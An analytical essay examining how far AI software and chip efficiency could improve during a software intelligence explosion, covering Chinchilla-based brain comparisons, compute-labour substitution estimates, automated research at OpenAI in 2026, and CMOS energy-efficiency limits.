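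The third step shows why extending the law this far is doubtful. It treats an educated adult as the equal of a model with 390 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and its training took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 60 times as much as the smaller model's, according to Epoch AI figures cited in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper describes GPT-2's output as grammatical but essentially meaningless. If people learned only as well as the Chinchilla law allows, they would be worse than GPT-2. They are far better, so the law doesn't describe how brains turn data into ability, and a saving calculated from it may be badly wrong.

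Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The formula adds the loss from limited parameters to the loss from limited data, so extra parameters can only partly make up for missing data. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about a tenth as much data as a well-balanced model with the same loss. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a difference of close to a millionfold. The brain's large number of synapses can explain at most a factor of 10 of that difference, so people must be on a different scaling curve.

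This leaves the size of the gain uncertain. A learner that gets a lot out of each experience might have little to gain from more of them, or it might go on improving for thousands of years. Forethought accepts that the brain's best balance between size and data could be completely different from Chinchilla's. Its remaining argument is that animals don't live long enough to collect the data that a brain of this size could use, so evolution could not have given them more. That is a good reason to think the brain is undertrained, but it doesn't show by how much.

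The number also depends on what counts as a data point, and one per second is a convention. If only the 200 million tokens of language count, the same calculation gives a saving of 6.2 OOMs. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that sight, sound and the other senses would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and at 100 billion the saving drops to 1.3 OOMs. The choice of unit can therefore change the result by 4.9 OOMs, more than the width of Forethought's range of 1 to 5. One reason to prefer the smaller count, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, is that blind and deaf people take in much less through the senses but have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

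Achieving this gain would take an enormous amount of data. With 10²⁴ FLOP and 20 data points per parameter, the learner with the best balance of size and data has about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion data points. At one data point per second, that is about 57,000 years of experience, or roughly 1,800 times what a person takes in over 30 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the shortfall at roughly 10,000-fold.

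Although 1.8 trillion tokens is not many for an AI, Forethought multiplies this gain by the gains from relevance and quality, so nearly all of those tokens would have to be directly useful for AI research and as good as the teaching of the best human teachers. Very little such material exists, so AI systems would have to produce it. Forethought warns that this could take a lot of compute, which developers didn't need to use when they could train on the internet. On a fixed stock of chips, compute used to make data is not available for training. The three data gains therefore compete with one another, and multiplying their upper figures, which gives 8.5 OOMs, probably overstates the combined gain.

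Without the gain from more data, the other six gains would multiply to between 2.9 and 9 OOMs, with a centre of 5.9.

### The dispute over the range

Readers questioned the range in online comments when Forethought published the paper. One had read it carefully twice and found no argument for 4 to 10 OOMs specifically. This reader asked why better data quality could be worth 300-fold but not 3,000-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain these numbers. The reader also worried that the paper's length, growth equations and simulation would lead people to overestimate how much evidence supported its forecast.

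Davidson conceded much of this, agreeing that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is wider than the simulation's range and that the figure for better learning algorithms is especially ungrounded. Forethought added a warning to the paper that the gains from escaping physical constraints and from better algorithms could plausibly exceed its upper estimates. Davidson also thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

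Davidson still thought the paper contains some evidence about the ceiling. For some of the gains, such as those from relevance and from differences between people, it gives reasoning that a reader can follow and dispute. The interviews also identified several large improvements on the brain, when they could have found none. Davidson also pointed out that 10 OOMs is more than the total efficiency gain many technologies have ever achieved, and about as much as computing hardware has achieved.

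Finnveden argued that the top of the range should be higher. Forethought had cut it because 14 OOMs seemed extreme, but nobody has reference points for what arbitrarily advanced technology could do. Gains on this scale have some precedent, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, although Finnveden admitted that this example was somewhat cherry-picked. Forethought was also sceptical because Epoch AI has found no efficiency gain much larger than 2 OOMs. Finnveden questioned this reason because Epoch AI measured downward gains, and there may be much more room for upward gains, which the ceiling refers to.

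Davidson agreed that this last point weakened the case against a high ceiling. Davidson found the transistor example less convincing, because transistors in 1969 were far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts at the level of the brain. When Davidson reran the simulation with 16 OOMs as the top of the range for gains beyond the brain, the chance of a moderate explosion barely changed, but the most extreme outcomes became more likely. Davidson considered 16 OOMs a reasonable choice but personally thought it was too high.

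The objection that the range lacks support is the more damaging of the two, because it applies to the bottom of the range as well as the top. The interviews and the list provide reasonable evidence that better learners than the brain are possible, but very little evidence about how much better. Someone who thinks that the gains overlap heavily, and that we can't infer anything about brains from the Chinchilla law, could defend 2 or 3 OOMs as easily as Finnveden can defend 14.

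### When a new paradigm breaks the measure

All of these figures assume that effective compute remains a meaningful measure over the whole range, which is true only if the curve relating compute to capability keeps roughly the same shape as software improves. A fundamentally different way of building AI could change that shape.

In reply to a reader, Davidson gave the example of a new kind of AI in which doubling the compute improves capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each OOM under the new paradigm is worth about 10 OOMs under the old one. If researchers then made the new software 100 times as efficient, it would be correct to call the gain either 2 OOMs within the new paradigm or 20 OOMs relative to the old software. The second figure is above the top of Forethought's range for the whole of software. If the old software could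 never match the new at any scale, the gain in effective compute would be infinite or undefined.

A milder version of this has already happened with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If a developer kept using the same Transformer and only bought more chips, they would therefore measure steady software progress relative to an LSTM, but none relative to an earlier run of that Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the choice of reference algorithm. A ceiling expressed in OOMs has the same weakness, because it depends on the choice of starting software and the size of the training run.

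*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses these findings to reject the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. It offers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once algorithmic quality, A, equals training compute, T, capability stays at T² however much further the algorithms improve. Under this model, 10 orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement could be possible in theory but add almost no capability on a company's existing chips.

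Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that current AI designs might not excel at every kind of intellectual task even with unlimited effective compute. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off in fields where no such check exists. Ord compares this to a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only reached 100% on the tasks it was built for.

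Ord also distinguishes several ceilings that a single number combines. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system that the same compute could support. Training data may lack information that people never put into words, or that depends on context. An explosion could also stall before reaching either limit because of limitations in the AI that started it. Forethought's list mixes these levels, since better data and coordination could come within the present paradigm, while a learning algorithm that surpasses evolution's might need a new one. Forethought says its model underestimates the chances of both very large and very small explosions, because the model includes neither a radical shift to new methods nor an early end to progress with the present ones.

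## Whether a fixed chip stock halts software progress early

Software headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs matters only if AI researchers can use it. During a software explosion, a company's research labour keeps growing while its stock of chips for experiments stays fixed. If research needs both, a shortage of experiments could slow progress long before software reaches its ceiling.

### How well labour can replace compute

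Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the company to use 2% more compute per researcher. At an elasticity of zero, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

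Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this elasticity into a growth model:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is software efficiency, and F is the research effort that a company gets from its experimental compute, K, and its labour, L, which includes people and AI. Each further percentage gain in software is easier to find than the last if φ is above 1, and harder if φ is below 1. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. Whitfill and Wu hold K fixed, let AI labour grow in proportion to A, and work out when A explodes.

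| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is compute's share of research effort |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a fixed chip stock caps research effort, however much labour the company adds. Software growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion. When the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace the missing compute, and the condition for accelerating growth is that returns to research, r, exceed 1.

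If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort feeds back into progress. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), put compute's share at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research, r, to a third of their uncorrected value. Their growth rates for software, compute and staff imply an r of just under 1 before this correction and about 0.3 after it.

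### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

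The analysis has two versions. The compute version treats research compute as the input that labour might replace. The frontier version instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to a company's largest training runs. Each of these experiments takes more compute as those runs grow.

| Sample or method | Elasticity, compute version | Elasticity, frontier version |
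|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, and the main frontier estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the frontier version implies that labour can't replace experiments at all. The compute version instead implies that labour replaces compute easily.

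The two versions disagree because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell, as we would expect if compute is a good substitute for labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. The companies still spent a growing share on them, which suggests that they couldn't easily use labour instead.

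The frontier estimate is weaker than its consistency suggests. Research compute in these data is always assumed to be a third of training compute, and the frontier version controls for training compute, so research compute has no independent variation. In effect, the calculation tests only whether companies facing relatively high wages employed fewer people than their training compute would predict. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumed ratio could make this estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

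Calculating compute prices differently lowers the compute version's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold that determines whether an explosion is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues, among other replies to the bottleneck objection, that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips, so labour and experiments grow together. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any elasticity, so the bottleneck disappears and an explosion needs only r above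 1.

A sceptic can respond that only near-frontier experiments matter. If a useful test takes 1% of the company's compute, the company can run 100 at a time, however good its software is. This is because better software improves the test and the full training run equally.

Davidson answers that researchers may not need tests that large. If AI researchers learned to predict the results of a full run from tests a thousand times smaller, they could run a thousand times as many. They could also waste fewer experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully and stopping unpromising runs early. If nine in ten of a company's experiments now teach it nothing, avoiding that waste entirely would let it run 10 times as many useful ones. But these gains end once no experiment is wasted and the tests can't shrink further without becoming uninformative.

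Davidson also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against a rigid limit. However, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, which may have made up for some of the lost experiments, and larger training runs may have produced much of the measured progress.

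### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the evidence for this last possibility. A team mostly from the research group MIT FutureTech first trained small Transformers with one component changed at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The team then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the reductions grew with scale.

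The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but the savings from refinements made since 2017 did not. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that takes more compute. The group calculated that the gain from switching to the Chinchilla law from an earlier one that gave large models too little data also depends on scale.

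The improvements since 2012 that the group could account for come to 3,360-fold, or 3.5 OOMs, when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² FLOP. The two scale-dependent advances supply 3.1 of these OOMs, and everything else supplies 0.4. This is a long extrapolation. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

If these figures are roughly right, past software progress is a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips. Much of the measured gain came from training compute growing about fourfold a year, and that part stops when the chip stock is fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in algorithms.

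This objection is more about the pace of progress than its ceiling. A company with a fixed but very large stock of chips would get the full benefit of a new algorithm at that scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that when software gains depend on scale, they can add much more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one. The switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer was worth about 2.5 OOMs at 10²² FLOP. A comparable invention might be worth more at the 10²⁸ FLOP that Forethought assumes for the first automated researcher. Large gains would still be possible, but they would depend on rare inventions of this kind.

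Small experiments are also bad at finding such inventions. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale looks unremarkable in a small test, and might even do worse than existing methods until the training run is large enough. Small experiments may therefore miss the most valuable ideas, which weakens Davidson's reply about them. Researchers can test an idea at several small sizes and extend the trend, as the MIT group did, but a small error in the slope produces a large error in the prediction after several OOMs.

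*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies to the scale objection. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected ever more compute and had little reason to look for other kinds. If chips were fixed for a long time, AI researchers would search for algorithms that make better use of the compute they had.

Progress on small models gives this reply some support. According to the same paper, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or 0.4 a year, close to the usual estimates for language models in general. But this gain came from reaching a small, fixed target with less training, and it doesn't show that researchers could raise the capability of a fixed training run as quickly.

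### Erdil and Barnett's limit of one order of magnitude

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the most pessimistic estimate, that a software explosion would probably run out of experiments before software had improved tenfold. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated a good deal of research work without dramatically accelerating science.

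Erdil and Barnett take their figure for the strength of the bottleneck from a study of US manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They say an elasticity this low would end an explosion after less than one order of magnitude, but they know of no good estimate for AI research and can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil gives the need for real-world data as another reason to doubt a software-only explosion.

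They don't show the calculation behind the one-OOM figure. Forethought tries to reconstruct it with a standard economic formula:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Compute and labour both start at 1. If compute stays there and labour grows without limit, the speed of software progress approaches ½^(1/ρ). For an elasticity of 0.7, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make progress only 5 times as fast as at the start (Davidson rounds ρ and gets 6). Full automation as Forethought defines it, with 900 times the labour, would already make it 4.5 times as fast. Almost all of the possible speed-up would arrive at once, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

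The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. It is a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, a factor of 32 at 0.83, and a factor of about 500,000 at 0.95. An elasticity just below 1 therefore still imposes a limit, but one so high that it would hardly restrict a real explosion. The limit also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, it would fall from 5 to 2.6 if compute had a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, and rise to 13 if the weight were one-third.

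Davidson gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in a factory:

- Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several OOMs.
- Their estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose whole research staff matched its best researcher would progress 6 times as fast as one whose staff matched its median researcher.
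- Over longer periods the estimates are higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- AI can improve by several routes, including better tools around a model, and a company needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments.

These are good reasons not to apply the manufacturing figure to AI, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson estimates one by working backwards from the speed limit. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and therefore puts the most likely elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range is as uncertain as the intuitions about speed it is based on, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the limit is low.

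Within this range, bottlenecks would hardly matter at first. With 1,000 times the starting labour, the formula gives a 10-fold speed-up at an elasticity of 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the speed-ups are 20-fold and 316-fold.

### Labour and compute in automated research

By 2026, AI was adding research labour far faster than companies could add chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of labour to compute is therefore moving well outside the range Whitfill and Wu could study.

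It is harder to tell what the extra labour has achieved. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record could be due to agents, chips or both. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

An episode that summer also suggests that compute was scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing assigned to them in one set of training workloads fell by 59% within a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, though this doesn't show how well extra labour could have replaced the chips.

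AI agents that do research also need chips to run on, so a company with a fixed stock must divide it between running agents and running experiments. In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold, according to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so it must have started below 1%. The shift suggests that OpenAI considered some chips more valuable for running agents than for running experiments. That would make sense if research labour can easily replace experiments, but also if both are essential and labour had been scarcer.

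Agents are also better at some research tasks than others. Citing OpenAI's November figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running models. Their success at checking runs supports Davidson's point about better use of experiments, because an agent that spots a failing run early saves compute.

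Adding more agents like today's may bring diminishing returns even when chips are available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of experiments. People working on the same problem achieve a further 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labour.

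The same paper roughly estimates whether the whole feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more chips or people. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and finds that each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% to sustain acceleration. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them 4 times as productive over a period in which the index rose 16 points, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. This probably overstates the rise in research effort, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and labour is only one input to research. The loop was therefore too weak over that period, although the paper finds signs that it is getting stronger.

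None of this measures the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### How far software could get

A bottleneck in this kind of model limits the speed of research but not the number of OOMs software can eventually gain. To compare the views, suppose software initially improves threefold a year and research jumps to its speed limit, S, on the first day and stays there. After t years, software has improved by a factor of (1 + 1.1 × S × t ÷ r)^r. The table uses equal weights for labour and compute, with r at 1, the value in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and at a more favourable 2.

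| Elasticity | Speed limit | OOMs after 1 year (r = 1 to r = 2) | OOMs after 10 years (r = 1 to r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 0.7 (Erdil and Barnett) | 5 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| 0.83 (bottom of Davidson's range) | 32 | 1.6 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 3.1 to 5.5 | 4.1 to 7.5 |

These figures are upper limits for each elasticity and value of r, because research would take time to reach full speed. Erdil and Barnett's claim of less than one OOM matches the first-year figure at an elasticity of 0.7 and an r of 1. The same assumptions allow nearly 2 OOMs over ten years, but no company would keep its chips fixed for that long. On Erdil and Barnett's view, the 11 OOMs at the middle of Forethought's range are irrelevant to a software explosion, because new chips would arrive long before software gained even a third of them.

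Under the scale-dependence argument, how far software can progress on a fixed chip stock depends on the kind of advances AI researchers find. If they found only refinements like those since 2017, which together with other minor advances contributed 0.4 OOMs in over a decade, they would need an enormous speed-up to approach the ceiling. If they found inventions as valuable as the Transformer was at 10²² FLOP, between four and five of them would cover 11 OOMs.

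If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, or if the elasticity is above 1, the fixed chip stock does not itself limit software progress. Software could then improve by the full 6 to 16 OOMs, provided r stays above 1 for long enough.

Davidson falls between these extremes and expects bottlenecks to matter only after a few OOMs. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software raises effective training compute by at least 5 OOMs in under a year without more hardware. In the model above, with an r of 2, that requires an elasticity of at least 0.9, which excludes nearly half of the range Davidson considers most likely. The required elasticity would be lower if experiments needed less compute or research had higher returns.

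## How much more efficient present chip technology can become

If AI takes over chip research as well as software research, each new generation of chips adds compute beyond what a fixed stock of chips could supply. Davidson and colleagues expect 2 orders of magnitude of improvement within today's CMOS technology. They take this figure from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which models how a chip uses energy.

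The model estimates the least energy a CMOS chip could use per FLOP. The reciprocal is the highest possible number of FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues assume 4-bit precision, meaning the chip stores each number in 4 bits. Low-precision arithmetic uses less energy, and neural networks still perform well with it.

### The energy cost of one FLOP

A chip loses energy in three main ways: switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage through transistors that are not switching.

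The energy lost to switching per FLOP is the energy lost per switch multiplied by the number of switches per FLOP. The theoretical minimum per switch is the Landauer limit, but a transistor that has to hold a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times as much. Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so their lower estimate is 30 switches. Their upper estimate of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, all of them switching. Real chips have overhead on this scale because much of their circuitry directs the arithmetic instead of performing it. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, appears to use around ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

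The energy lost in the wires depends on their capacitance, the charge they take up per volt. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in 15 years, so shorter wires and lower voltages offer most of the room for improvement. The loss rises with the square of the voltage, so a cut from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would reduce it 36-fold. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues consider this unrealistic for complex circuits, where the difference between on and off would be too small to rely on.

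Adding the two costs gives:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 4-bit multiplier, without and with overhead |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | a tenfold improvement, or none |
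| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing of the smallest future transistors |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | one for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts today |

Leakage is too small to include. Chips leak power steadily, so the energy leaked per FLOP is the chip's total leakage power divided by the number of FLOP it performs each second. With an older type of transistor, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, most of the 700 watts the H100 draws. Newer, fin-shaped transistors would leak about 0.01 watts in total, or 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP at the H100's speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

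At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Together they use about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, ten times as much as leakage. This total corresponds to 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each input's range and calculates the result. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about half the figure from the middle values. It is lower partly because the larger of the two losses largely determines each result, so a high value for either loss is enough to make efficiency low. The simulation also allows for unknown correlations between the inputs, which widens the spread of results.

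The correct range for the wires alone is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ because it multiplies by the voltage instead of its square. This error probably did not affect the simulation, since the formula given for the simulation uses the square.

### From 4 bits to 16

In early 2023 most AI training used 16-bit numbers, so the 4-bit result needs converting to 16-bit. The simplest way to multiply two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit multiplication therefore takes 4² = 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit falls to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule.

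The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Dividing the limit by this figure gives 207, or 2.3 OOMs. The 200-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues cite comes from this calculation.

The simulation's standard deviation is 0.7 OOMs, a factor of five. One standard deviation either side of 207 runs from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues summarise the room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. The number of transistors switched per FLOP is the largest source of this uncertainty, since its range spans 2 OOMs. That number depends partly on the chip's purpose, because general-purpose chips need a lot of control circuitry, while specialised chips can share it among many arithmetic units.

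### Headroom from the chips of 2026

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, now on sale, has replaced the H100 as the right baseline. NVIDIA lists the performance of 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. For the chip alone, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the operating mode. The table uses the higher figure; the lower one would reduce the headroom by 0.1 OOMs.

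| Precision | CMOS limit, FLOP per joule | Rubin data centre | Rubin chip alone | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.2 to 2.3 OOMs |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.0 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 2.2 OOMs |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.5 OOMs |

At matched precision, about 2 OOMs is still a fair estimate of the headroom four years after the H100. The headroom is largest at 4 bits because Rubin performs 4-bit operations only 8.75 times as fast as 16-bit ones, whereas under the model they should be 16 times as efficient.

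Comparing a limit at one precision with performance at another gives very different headroom estimates for the same chip. The 4-bit limit is 3.5 OOMs above Rubin's 16-bit performance, while the 16-bit limit is 1.3 OOMs above its 4-bit performance. NVIDIA's headline 4-bit figure for running models, 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, is higher than the 4-bit figure used here, but it is "sparse", meaning it counts operations the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. The table uses only "dense" figures, which exclude skipped operations.

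The 3.5 OOMs would apply to a developer that trains in 16-bit today and could switch to 4-bit without losing quality. About 0.9 of those OOMs would come from the switch, which Rubin already supports, and the rest from better chips. But training well in 4-bit takes new algorithms, and Forethought counts everything except the chips as software. Including the switch in both the chip headroom and the software headroom would therefore count it twice.

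Most of the recent progress has come from lower precision. Rubin at 4 bits is about 11 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, but when both run at 16 bits it is only 1.2 times as efficient, or 1.6 times in the lower-power mode. NVIDIA's previous generation may have been more efficient than Rubin at 16 bits. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the B100 was to deliver 1,750 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which would leave 2.1 OOMs of headroom.

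These figures make the historical trend harder to extend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. At that rate, efficiency would rise by 0.15 OOMs a year and reach the CMOS limit about 16 years after the H100. Four years of this trend should have brought a 3.8-fold gain. NVIDIA's designers seem to have focused on 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic instead, and they can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

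### The two baselines in Forethought's estimate

Davidson and colleagues use different baselines for the efficiency gains possible within CMOS and beyond it. Their 200-fold gain within CMOS is measured from the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits. For the larger gap to the Landauer limit, they start from the roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule that they say chips of early 2025 can reach, which is about seven times as high.

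No H100 figure at 16 bits comes near 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so that number probably refers to a newer chip at lower precision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 3.5 times that of the previous chip, Blackwell, which puts Blackwell at 10¹⁶. If a Blackwell chip draws about a kilowatt, it performs 10¹³ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. However, the calculation for the Landauer limit assumes 8-bit numbers.

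The 2 OOMs depend less on the choice of baseline than they might have. If the baseline of 10¹³ FLOP per joule is an 8-bit figure, the headroom within CMOS is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹³, or about 120-fold (2.1 OOMs). If it is a 4-bit figure, the headroom is 2.7 OOMs. Rubin now reaches between 7 × 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP per joule at 8 bits, so the baseline roughly fits the chips of 2026, whatever Davidson and colleagues had in mind. But the 2 OOMs and the larger figure start from different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gain available beyond CMOS.

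### Joules, wafers and dollars

FLOP per joule is the right measure when power is the scarce resource. If a company can get only 100 megawatts, chips that are twice as efficient give it twice the compute. Davidson and colleagues chose the unit for a different reason. They measure the limits of chip production by the energy available to run chips, and multiplying that energy by FLOP per joule gives total compute. Ho and colleagues similarly calculate that a year of the world's energy supply could power a training run of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP on 16-bit chips at the CMOS limit.

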